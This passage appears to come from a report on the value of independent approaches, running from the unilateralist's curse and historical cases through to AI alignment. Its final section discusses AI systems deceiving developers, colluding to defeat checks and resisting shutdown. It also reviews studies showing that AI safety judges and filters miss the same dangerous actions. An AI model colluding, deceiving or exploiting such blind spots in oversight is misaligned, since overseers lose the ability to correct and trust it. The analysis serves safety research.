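| Six of the ten must approve | 0.015% | 0.16% |

Having many institutions watch for danger independently helps when one warning is enough to prevent a disaster, but letting many act independently is harmful when one mistake is enough to cause it. The third row shows that giving everyone a veto also has a drawback. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

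Nobody in these examples has to be selfish or reckless. In the paper's model, every actor wants what is best for everyone, and each one's estimate of a project's value is the true value plus a random error. If *p* is the chance that one actor mistakes a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* actors does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the project's true value is −1, then *p* is about 16 per cent, and the chance that somebody goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four actors and 82 per cent with ten. The actor with the highest estimate is the one who acts, and that estimate gets further above the truth as the group grows, even though the average estimate tends to get closer to it.

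These figures hold only if the laboratories err independently. If a fifth of each laboratory's mistakes came from a cause that misled all ten at once, the chance that at least one proceeded would fall from 65 to about 57 per cent, but the chance that six wrongly approved would rise from 0.015 to about 2 per cent. A vote therefore protects people much better when the voters reach their opinions by different methods.

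### How to restrain the most optimistic actor

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone become less willing to do so. They suggest three ways to follow it.

Actors can share their data and reasoning before anyone decides. This may resolve their disagreement, but it takes time, the actors may not know who the others are, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous.

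They can also discount their own judgement. Anyone about to proceed alone should ask what the project is probably worth, given that everyone else considered it and declined. In one example, where projects are as likely to be good as bad, a lone actor should proceed whenever the estimated value is above zero. With two actors, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, at least 1. Few people could do this calculation for a real decision, but the more actors there are, the higher the estimate each should require.

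Finally, actors can keep their own opinions but defer to the group when they act, which the paper summarises as "comply in action, defy in thought". They might follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or, if they can't communicate, do what they think a vote would decide. American microbiologists created a new procedure of this kind in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety rules. National laws are not always enough, because when a hazard crosses borders, the most permissive country may decide for the rest.

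A vote also raises the question of who should take part. If only those able to carry out a project can vote, the result may be biased in its favour, because some people who thought it a bad idea will never have acquired the ability. The consequences might also fall on millions of people who have no vote. Bostrom and colleagues do not settle who should vote.

### Objections to deferring to the group

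The most obvious objection comes from historical cases such as Daniel Ellsberg's. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have opposed the leak. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that universal conformity would have improved history. They reply that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures, and that a wider group of voters might have supported Ellsberg. They also argue that strong pressure to obey authority once held mavericks back, so the unilateralist's curse may have brought the amount of independent action closer to the right level. That pressure is weaker in modern science, which rewards originality.

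*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, answers that the pressure to conform is still strong and that a general principle of conformity would slow progress almost everywhere. It recommends arguing about specific harms instead. One commenter adds that the members of a majority may all have taken their opinion from the same guru, in which case the majority deserves little more weight than one person. The commenter advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which is close to what Bostrom and colleagues recommend.

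Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks existing institutions often control the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because many later tests check for side effects. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme harms, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. This seems the right way to limit the principle, because researchers remain free to pursue unpopular ideas in most of science and have to defer only where a mistake could be very large and no later check would catch it.

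### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms to those in known life, but nobody has made one. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders refuse to support work to create them.

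The warning's signatories included immunologists, ecologists and experts on plant disease as well as synthetic biologists. This range matters because a researcher who knows how to build a cell does not necessarily know how an immune system would respond to it. Some signatories, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala, had earlier hoped to make a mirror cell themselves. A vote limited to laboratories able to make one might later exclude these researchers, because they have stopped working toward that ability.

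The timing also helped, because the group thought that making mirror bacteria was at least a decade away and so could propose a rule before any laboratory could break it. In 2025, scientists and policymakers continued the discussion at meetings in Paris and Manchester, and UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. Researchers still disagreed about which research to restrict. Individual mirror molecules are not alive and may be useful as medicines, and some researchers who study them feared that restrictions would extend to their work.

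The 2024 call has no legal force, so one laboratory with a willing funder could ignore it. But it meets the demand for arguments about specific harms and describes the kind of evidence that would change its recommendation. Independent teams can look for that evidence in several ways without making a mirror organism. If one team concludes that the danger is exaggerated, it should have to persuade the others before anyone builds such an organism.

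## What past technological dangers show

Nobody yet knows whether mirror bacteria would be as dangerous as the 38 scientists fear. With some older technologies, people eventually learned which experts had been right, so these cases help check arguments that otherwise depend on models and invented numbers. Advocates of diversity can point to several in which a second approach exposed an error or supplied a solution. Some of these cases are more complicated than the usual accounts suggest, and one account is partly false.

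### Los Alamos, 1944

Scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico considered several designs for the first atomic bombs. In the gun design, an ordinary explosive fires one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. In the implosion design, explosives surround a ball of plutonium and crush it. Engineers had long experience with guns, but nobody had made an explosion converge evenly on a centre. The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, therefore put most of the effort into a plutonium gun and assigned a small group to develop implosion as a backup. According to the US Department of Energy, the head of weapons engineering gave implosion a low priority, and the physicist Seth Neddermeyer carried out the early tests in relative obscurity.

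The gun would work only if plutonium atoms rarely split on their own. Otherwise the chain reaction would begin before the two pieces met, and the bomb would fizzle. The first samples, from a particle accelerator at Berkeley, looked acceptable. In April 1944 the laboratory received its first reactor-made plutonium, which split spontaneously five times as often. Plutonium left in a reactor absorbs extra neutrons, and some of it becomes plutonium-240, a form that splits much more readily. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned of this, but nobody had expected so much plutonium-240, according to Physics Today's *A bet, Little Boy, and spontaneous fission*. Further tests on the Berkeley samples would not have revealed the problem, because it came from the way reactors make plutonium.

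On 17 July 1944 the laboratory gave up the plutonium gun, and within two weeks Oppenheimer moved most of its resources to implosion, a backup that was far from ready. *The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System* (2021) notes that in the spring of 1944 scientists knew almost nothing about how to turn many separate explosions into one converging explosion. But they had some experimental results and a promising suggestion from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had argued in late 1943 for a much faster and more violent compression. They successfully tested an implosion bomb in July 1945.

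Coordination helped here. Oppenheimer had continued work on the second approach, implosion, and could reassign hundreds of people to it. Scientists competing for credit would have been slow to switch on their own. But the same leaders had neglected implosion until von Neumann, a visitor, argued for it.

The wider Manhattan Project also used several methods to enrich uranium. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes one of the project's leaders, James Conant, who warned in 1942 that anyone who dropped a method too early might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". The project still dropped some methods, including thermal diffusion, which survived because the physicist Philip Abelson went on developing it separately for the Navy. When the two remaining methods ran into trouble in 1944, Oppenheimer suggested using Abelson's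 process to enrich the uranium slightly before it entered the other plants. By April 1945 the managers had found that all three methods worked best in sequence.

The wartime deadline was a reason to pursue several approaches at once, because the project's leaders had no time to try them one after another. Lenfle thinks that with more time they would probably have done more basic research first. But they also had an enormous budget, so they could fund a second approach without underfunding the first. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, later concluded that the benefits of adding approaches fell quickly after the third or fourth.

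### Castle Bravo, 1954

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It released 15 megatons instead of the 6 its planners expected, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The usual explanation, which Ord and colleagues also gave, is that the designers overlooked lithium-7, the more common form of lithium, which can produce extra tritium for the fusion reaction.

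The lithium explanation, repeated in popular histories and in Los Alamos's own documents, now appears to be wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024) report in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield, according to calculations with modern computer codes at Los Alamos. A colleague at Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, got similar results with that laboratory's codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers made some other error, perhaps in their equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, but think the real cause may never be known.

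This makes it hard to say whether a second team would have predicted the yield correctly. If lithium-7 had been the cause, another team would probably have made the same mistake, because nobody had measured the reaction properly. One of the first papers on it came out on the day of the test, with an estimate about a seventh of the modern value. Livermore had a team designing hydrogen bombs in 1954, but its record gives little reason for confidence. Its device in the same test series released only 0.11 megatons, which convinced the organisers that another planned device would not work either.

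The error in predicting Bravo's yield may also matter less than people think. Fallout from the test exposed about 665 islanders to excessive radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, show that the designers told the test's organisers eleven days beforehand that safety planning should allow for 15 megatons, although they did not expect a yield that high. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the islands would have been contaminated even at the expected yield. The forecasters had assumed that debris carried into the stratosphere would stay there until it was fairly harmless. After a 10-megaton test in 1952, searchers had accounted for only about 5 per cent of the debris, which seemed to support this assumption. In 1954 a great deal of Bravo's debris came down within hours.

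Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet for the US Defense Department, so neither was a disinterested judge of the people who ran the test. But their account gives a better answer to whether a second team would have helped. An Air Force officer, Lieutenant Colonel Lulejian, later claimed that his own forecasting method would have shown the danger to the islands. Kunkle and Ristvet reply that Lulejian also believed little fallout came from the stratosphere, so his method would have put the hazardous area elsewhere. If they are right, a second forecast would have helped only by dropping this shared assumption.

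### Nuclear winter, 1982–83

For decades, American studies of nuclear war focused on blast, fire and radioactive fallout. By the 1970s they also covered damage to the ozone layer and the effect of dust on the climate. Some studies in the mid-1960s had mentioned that smoke might affect the climate, but according to Physics Today, nobody estimated the effect until 1982.

The estimate came from Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist, and John Birks. Crutzen had recently collected smoke in Brazil to find out how much carbon dioxide burning forests released. According to the American Institute of Physics, he then read a 1975 report on nuclear war by the US National Academy of Sciences and saw that it had concentrated on dust and had not fully accounted for smoke. Crutzen and Birks calculated how much sunlight the smoke would block if a war burned a million square kilometres of forest. In 1983 Richard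 Turco and four colleagues, some of whom had studied dust storms on Mars, added smoke from burning cities. They found that temperatures over large regions could stay below freezing for months, even in summer, and Turco named the effect "nuclear winter".

Of the six cases, this one probably best supports the claim that a wide search finds hazards that specialists miss. The weapons experts had money and ability, but few of them studied smoke. A National Academies review for the US Defense Department credited the discovery to "unplanned, separate scientific developments". That is also a reason for caution, because the discovery depended on Crutzen happening to read the right report and could easily have come ten years later. A funder could have improved the odds cheaply by asking a few people who studied fires, volcanoes and other planets to look for gaps in the 1975 report.

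Diverse approaches have been much less successful at settling how severe a nuclear winter would be. Turco's team used a simple model that left out winds and the heat stored in the oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found considerably milder cooling. Other researchers disagreed about how much fuel would burn. According to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024), research largely died down after the Cold War and revived in the 2000s, when scientists began to model a war between India and Pakistan. Some of these models predicted severe cooling worldwide, but in 2018 a Los Alamos team calculated that far less soot would reach the stratosphere. Each side has criticised the other's assumptions about the fires.

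The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) identifies major uncertainties at every stage, from the number of weapons to the effects on society. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as still divided. The Academies recommend coordinated comparisons of different models. If several groups simulate the same war with the same fires, they can tell which differences in their results come from the models and which come from their starting assumptions. Coordination makes a diversity of models more useful, because researchers can't tell which model is wrong if each one simulates a different war.

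The committee also wanted researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes, according to the Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. This is sensible advice for most military planning, but studying existential risk still requires someone to examine the extremes.

### The ozone hole, 1985

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone in the stratosphere, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Over the next decade, most computer models predicted a slow loss of a few per cent. But in May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone above their Halley station each October had fallen by about a third since the 1960s.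 They had measured the ozone from the ground with an instrument designed in the 1920s.

An American satellite had also been measuring ozone since 1978. NASA's software marked readings below a certain level as suspect but kept them. The popular story that it threw them away as errors, and that scientists recovered them only after the British had published, is false. Richard McPeters, one of the NASA scientists, later recalled that the team noticed a cluster of suspect readings over Antarctica in 1984. The team compared them with readings from a ground station at the South Pole, which showed normal ozone levels, but the station's figures turned out to be wrong. By the time the British paper appeared, the NASA team had submitted a summary of its findings to a conference.

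The true story complicates the case for a second method. The satellite readings were right, and an independent check with a faulty instrument delayed their acceptance. Farman had doubted the Halley readings partly because NASA had reported nothing unusual, which delayed the British too. When two methods disagree, people still have to find out which is mistaken. The long record from a single station, Halley, helped because a fall in ozone that continued year after year was hard to dismiss as an instrument fault. Shigeru Chubachi, a Japanese scientist, had presented low readings from another Antarctic station in 1984, but they covered too short a period to show a trend, and few people took notice.

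The models also shared an omission. They mostly treated ozone chemistry as reactions between gases, but in the Antarctic winter thin clouds form in the stratosphere, and reactions on the surfaces of their particles turn chlorine into forms that destroy ozone when sunlight returns. Some scientists at first blamed air currents or solar activity, and expeditions in 1986 and 1987 tested the rival explanations. Aircraft measurements inside the hole showed that ozone fell sharply where a reactive form of chlorine rose, which persuaded most of the remaining doubters.

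Coordination then helped turn the science into policy. Until the mid-1980s, separate national bodies had published assessments with different conclusions. About 150 scientists from several countries then wrote a joint assessment for NASA, the World Meteorological Organization and other agencies, which gave governments a common account of what was known. In September 1987 countries agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFCs by half. Governments signed the treaty before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole, although people often say that the hole led directly to it. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, wrote that they deliberately left the hole out of their case because its cause had not been established. The hole had more influence on the later decision to phase out CFCs completely.

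### Airborne spread of COVID-19, 2020

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) tweeted, "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." Its advisers on infection control believed the virus spread mainly on contaminated surfaces and through droplets that fall to the ground within a metre or two, so they recommended distance and handwashing and said much less about ventilation.

Some evidence supported their view. People caught the disease mostly from those close to them, and an average patient infected far fewer others than someone with measles, which everyone agreed was airborne. Scientists who study aerosols (particles small enough to float) answered that this evidence fit both explanations. Floating particles are most concentrated near the person who breathes them out, so they too would infect mostly people close by.

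The aerosol scientists also questioned many medical guidelines' assumption that any particle wider than 5 micrometres is a droplet that quickly falls. In still air, a 5-micrometre particle released at head height takes about half an hour to reach the floor, and much larger ones can float long enough to cross a room. The historian Katherine Randall and several aerosol scientists later traced the 5-micrometre limit to research on tuberculosis. Particles have to be about that small to reach the deepest part of the lungs, where tuberculosis takes hold, and health authorities had apparently confused this size with the size at which particles stop floating.

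Outbreaks helped to expose the mistake of discounting airborne spread of COVID-19. On 10 March 2020, 61 people attended a choir practice in Washington State, and 53 of them became ill, including the person thought to have brought the virus. Droplets and shared surfaces could not easily explain so many infections. In July, Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an appeal, supported by 239 scientists, for health authorities to recognise airborne spread. The WHO soon acknowledged that it was possible in crowded rooms, but its public advice did not clearly describe it as a main route until 2021.

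Centralised advice made this error more harmful, because many governments and hospitals followed the WHO. Japan's experience shows the value of a second institution. By March 2020 its experts had studied clusters of cases and were telling people to avoid closed spaces, crowds and close contact. They based this advice on epidemiology, without first settling the dispute about particle sizes.

Some scientists understood aerosols, but they had little influence on the body that gave the advice. Its advisers specialized in infection control and looked for clinical trials and studies of patients, while the aerosol scientists relied more on physics and measurements of air. A scientific community can therefore contain the right approach and still fail to use it. Some of the infection-control specialists' caution was reasonable, because hospitals were short of the masks that protect best against aerosols.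 But the shortage was a reason to ration masks, and people could still have opened windows.

### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a programme to develop, make and distribute COVID-19 vaccines. Its leaders chose to support several types of vaccine and to aim for two candidates of each. The types included messenger RNA vaccines, which give cells instructions for making a viral protein; viral-vector vaccines, which deliver such instructions inside a harmless virus; and protein vaccines, which contain the protein itself. The main portfolio had six candidates.

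| Vaccine | Type | Efficacy in a main trial | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer–BioNTech | Messenger RNA | 95% | US authorisation in December 2020 |
| Moderna | Messenger RNA | 94% | US authorisation in December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | 66% | US authorisation in February 2021, later restricted because of rare blood clots |
| AstraZeneca–Oxford | Viral vector | 74% | Wide use abroad, but never authorised in the United States |
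| Novavax | Protein | 90% | US authorisation in July 2022 |
| Sanofi–GSK | Protein | 58% | Delayed by a dosing problem, then approved in Europe as a booster in late 2022 |

The trials took place at different times and in different places, so the percentages are not a fair ranking. The programme's leaders had also considered a fourth type, which uses a virus that can still multiply. Merck abandoned two such candidates in January 2021 because they produced weak immune responses.

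With hindsight, the government could have backed only the two messenger RNA vaccines and had the same doses in December 2020. But regulators had never approved a vaccine of this type, and a cautious planner might well have chosen a type with a longer record. If the government had relied on the two protein vaccines, Americans would have waited much longer.

As at Los Alamos, central direction and a large budget allowed the programme to pursue several approaches and fund each adequately. The government paid to manufacture doses before the trials had finished, as the Manhattan Project had built factories before its science was settled. Officials also encouraged the companies to use similar trial designs, which made the results easier to compare. But some of the work took place outside the programme. Pfizer refused American money for development and ran its own trial, although the government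 agreed to buy 100 million doses in advance. BioNTech, which had designed the vaccine, received support from the German government.

The portfolio was also less varied than it looked. All six vaccines trained the immune system to recognise the same part of the virus, its spike protein. The choice was well founded, but if it had been wrong, all six would probably have failed. When the Omicron variant appeared in late 2021 with many changes to its spike, all of them gave weaker protection against infection.

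### Remembered rescues and forgotten failures

People remember these cases partly because a second approach proved valuable, so the cases cannot show how often that happens. Suppose 100 outsiders challenge the experts and five are right. If those five become famous, along with one who was wrong, five of the six famous outsiders will have been right, even though only one in twenty of all the outsiders was. Lenfle chose the Manhattan Project because writers had long used it to illustrate the power of parallel approaches, which they might not have done if implosion had also failed.

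Some of the forgotten failures come from the same episodes. Before Castle Bravo, a Navy weather officer, Elbert Pate, warned that large nuclear explosions might set off typhoons. Kunkle and Ristvet report that other scientists found errors in Pate's reasoning, and that the task force withdrew his report but still studied the weather during the tests. It found no such effect. The Bravo test also made a rival bomb design obsolete after years of expensive work, just as workers were preparing to test it. In 2020, while aerosol scientists were challenging the WHO, other dissenters promoted the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19. Large trials found that it did not reduce deaths among hospital patients.

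The money and attention spent on these examples were not necessarily wasted. Nobody could have known beforehand which bomb design would work, and a quick study of Pate's theory took little effort compared with the danger the theory described. But anyone who uses history to decide how much diversity to fund needs to count such cases, and no one has compiled anything close to a complete list.

The cases also support different kinds of diversity. Los Alamos and Operation Warp Speed show that one authority can run several approaches, which is evidence for diversity of practice but not for dividing control among many institutions. Both also had a clear goal and a way to recognise success, which few problems in existential risk research have. The nuclear winter and early COVID-19 cases give more support to independent institutions, because the people who found the errors did not work for the bodies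 that made them.

None of the six cases threatened human extinction as an engineered pandemic might, though some researchers have feared that a severe nuclear winter could. In the other five cases, people found out what was wrong because they could measure the problem and survive it. They tested plutonium, tracked fallout, measured ozone loss for years and compared vaccines in trials. Nobody can test a nuclear winter, and after more than 40 years researchers using different models still disagree about how severe one would be.

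Before the first atomic test, some physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* reports that Emil Konopinski and colleagues examined the possible reactions and fairly definitively ruled this out, although they noted a "distant probability" that a reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed. Their analysis relied on well-established physics, and it was right. A single approach can therefore be enough to dismiss a feared catastrophe. But because the danger did not exist, the test would have gone equally well if their reasoning had contained a serious mistake.

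## Whether AI alignment techniques fail together

An alignment technique is a method meant to make an AI system behave as its developers or users intend. Researchers once hoped to find a single reliable technique, but many now expect to combine several imperfect ones, an approach known as defence in depth. The combination gives less protection if the techniques fail in the same circumstances.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) examined whether alignment techniques fail under the same conditions. Dung and Mai knew of no earlier study devoted to this question. They listed seven techniques and seven failure modes, which are conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. They then judged, mostly from the existing literature, which techniques were vulnerable to which failure modes.

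### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

The techniques are:

- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers of the kind that people rate highly.
- AI feedback: another AI model does some or all of the rating, guided by a written set of principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will end up performing better than its supervisor.
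- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress them.
- Scientist AI: a proposed kind of system that would explain observations and answer questions but would not pursue goals in the world.
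- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AI systems, developers train a stronger system on the combined result, and the process repeats.

Dung and Mai left out monitoring, safety testing and governance, which they regard as promising extra layers because they work so differently.

The failure modes are:

- Cost: the technique makes a system so expensive or so much less capable that developers refuse to use it.
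- Capability growth: AI systems become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps.
- Early deception: systems learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' aims.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check one another cooperate to defeat the check.
- Emergent misalignment: training on one narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. In one experiment, language models trained to write insecure computer code went on to misbehave in many unrelated areas.
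- Hard evaluation: judging a piece of work is about as difficult as doing it.
- Bad generalisation: a system behaves well in training but differently in new situations.

The table gives their published judgements on whether each technique is vulnerable.

| Technique | Cost | Capability growth | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
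| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

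### What the comparison suggests

The three cheapest ways of training a model to behave well share almost all their failure modes. AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same ones, and human feedback avoids only collusion, because people provide its ratings. Dung and Mai attribute this overlap to how developers now build AI systems. A model first acquires most of its abilities from a huge amount of text, and developers then correct its behaviour. All three techniques belong to the second stage, so a problem that arises in the first can threaten all of them.

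The techniques that avoid most of these problems have bigger practical drawbacks. A Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary systems for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a person to break down every task.

Debate and representation engineering look like the best affordable pair. Debate might expose a deceptive system that had learned to fool representation engineering. Representation engineering is less vulnerable than debate to collusion, emergent misalignment, difficulties in evaluation and rapid capability growth. Bad generalisation could still defeat both. Cost differs from the other conditions because a cheap technique cannot make up for an expensive one that nobody uses. Dung and Mai accept that researchers don't yet know whether debate works in practice or fits into ordinary training.

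Some of the other techniques may also be impossible to combine. Dung and Mai suggest that developers could keep a few in reserve. If AI systems began to resist being shut down, for example, it would help to have a different training method ready.

The published version contains several contradictions, all already in Dung and Mai's preprint. The table marks iterated amplification as not prone to early deception or collusion, but according to the text it may be prone to both. The text counts capability growth as a failure mode of Scientist AI, but the table marks this as "unclear". Representation engineering has a low cost in the table and the detailed analysis, but a "moderate" cost in the discussion. The first contradiction matters most because Dung and Mai recommend Scientist AI and iterated amplification for having the fewest failure modes. If the text is right, iterated amplification has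 four, twice as many as representation engineering. The finding about the three low-cost techniques holds whether the table or the text is right.

All these judgements are theoretical, and Dung and Mai call them "highly exploratory and uncertain". Identifying a shared failure mode also doesn't measure how closely two techniques' failures are correlated. Human feedback and debate are both vulnerable to capability growth, but human feedback may break down once AI systems are somewhat better than people at a task, whereas debate might work until they are far better. A moderately superhuman system would then defeat only human feedback. Techniques with different failure modes can also fail together if one event triggers both modes. For instance, a sudden jump in capability that also made systems deceptive could defeat both debate and representation engineering.

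### Measured overlap between safeguards

Experimenters have measured overlap between narrower safeguards, which check the requests or actions of existing AI models. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested five safeguards that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. One was a filter that checks the action's text for patterns using 174 fixed rules. The other four were AI judges, language models that read the action and give a verdict. Yang ran all five on 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block.

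| Pair of safeguards | Each misses alone | Both would miss if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges from one company | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rule filter and one of those judges | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

All six pairs of judges missed the same actions more often than chance would explain, even when the two judges came from different companies. The four pairs that combined the filter with a judge showed no detectable excess of shared misses. Yang cautions that this does not establish that the filter and a judge fail independently, because they missed so few actions together that a moderate link could have gone unnoticed.

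A safeguard's accuracy on its own did not predict how much it added to a combination. Yang gave the filter extra rules, and it missed 20 per cent fewer dangerous actions when used alone. But it caught nothing new when combined with any three judges, because they had already caught those actions. A crude blocklist that missed 86 per cent of dangerous actions caught a few that three judges had all missed.

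This is some of the clearest evidence that adding a different kind of check can help more than adding another good one of the same kind, but it has limits. The filter missed 53 per cent of the dangerous actions in one of Yang's three collections, which covered areas the rules were not written for. Nobody in the experiment was trying to evade the safeguards. The table also counts an action as caught if a judge referred it to a human. One judge made 47 such referrals, and counting referrals as misses reversed five of Yang's conclusions.

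*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) studied seven safeguards meant to stop language models from complying with harmful requests. The safeguards did not fail independently, but no pair's failures overlapped measurably more than those of two runs of the same test on an unprotected model. Much of the overlap arose because some requests were harder to stop than others, the effect that Eckhardt and Lee described for computer programs. Alotaibi and Ahmed could not tell whether the rest came from similarities between the safeguards.

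Yang had the same difficulty, with hard cases accounting for 32 to 62 per cent of the judges' excess joint failures, depending on the method of calculation. The cause of joint failures matters in practice because adding safeguards of the same kind helps only with cases that are merely hard.

### Looking inside the models

Developers might get a more independent check by examining a model's internal activity instead of its answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tests this with 15 models of very different sizes. Pairs of models judged the same claims, some true and some false. The paper compares their written verdicts with the readings of probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity.

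On average, both models in a pair accepted the same false claim 13.3 per cent of the time when they gave written verdicts, and 9.1 per cent of the time when the researchers used probes. The probes did better only because they were more accurate, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written verdicts (0.28 compared with 0.25, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the errors always coincide). The comparison does not show whether a probe and a written verdict tend to fail together, which matters more to someone who wants to use both.

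Pairing models from different families also helped less than expected. With one kind of probe, the correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another kind, that share rose slightly.

A simple example shows why. If two models each accept a proportion *p* of false claims and their errors have correlation *r*, both accept the same false claim with probability

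*p*<sup>2</sup> + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

If two models each accept 20 per cent of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept 9.8 per cent of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share to 8.2 per cent. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each model accepts only 15 per cent of false claims, the share falls to 6.8 per cent. Accuracy and difference therefore both matter when choosing a second checker, and a modest gain in accuracy can be worth more than a modest gain in difference.

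Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They paired each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so two models that both do this share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this test detected 30 to 78 per cent of the shared errors in written verdicts. In the remaining cases, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which the test could not distinguish from agreement on the right answer.

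### Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

In AI feedback, one model judges another, and developers also use language models to grade tests and watch for bad behaviour. Using a judge from another company seems like a way to avoid shared mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random guessing. In a second set of 349 models, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared more of their errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

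Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models after adjusting for the agreement that high accuracy alone produces. If the trend continues, AI systems will make more similar mistakes just as people rely more on AI to find those mistakes. Errors in the answer keys might explain part of the effect, since good models that gave the right answer would appear to be wrong together, but they could hardly explain all of it.

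Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy. In weak-to-strong training, the stronger model improved more on tasks where it differed more from its supervisor. Dung and Mai give weak-to-strong generalisation a single rating for each condition in their table, but these results suggest that its reliability depends partly on which two models a developer pairs.

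Large panels of AI judges can contain surprisingly little independent judgement. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people and estimated the number of independent votes as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

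where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main test. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on less than one item. The best single model did about as well as the panel or better, and more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. However, Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may have been reasonable minority readings.

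Panels can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, reports that a panel of 21 judge configurations outperformed every individual judge, even though the panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), however, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but counting votes could not identify which model was right.

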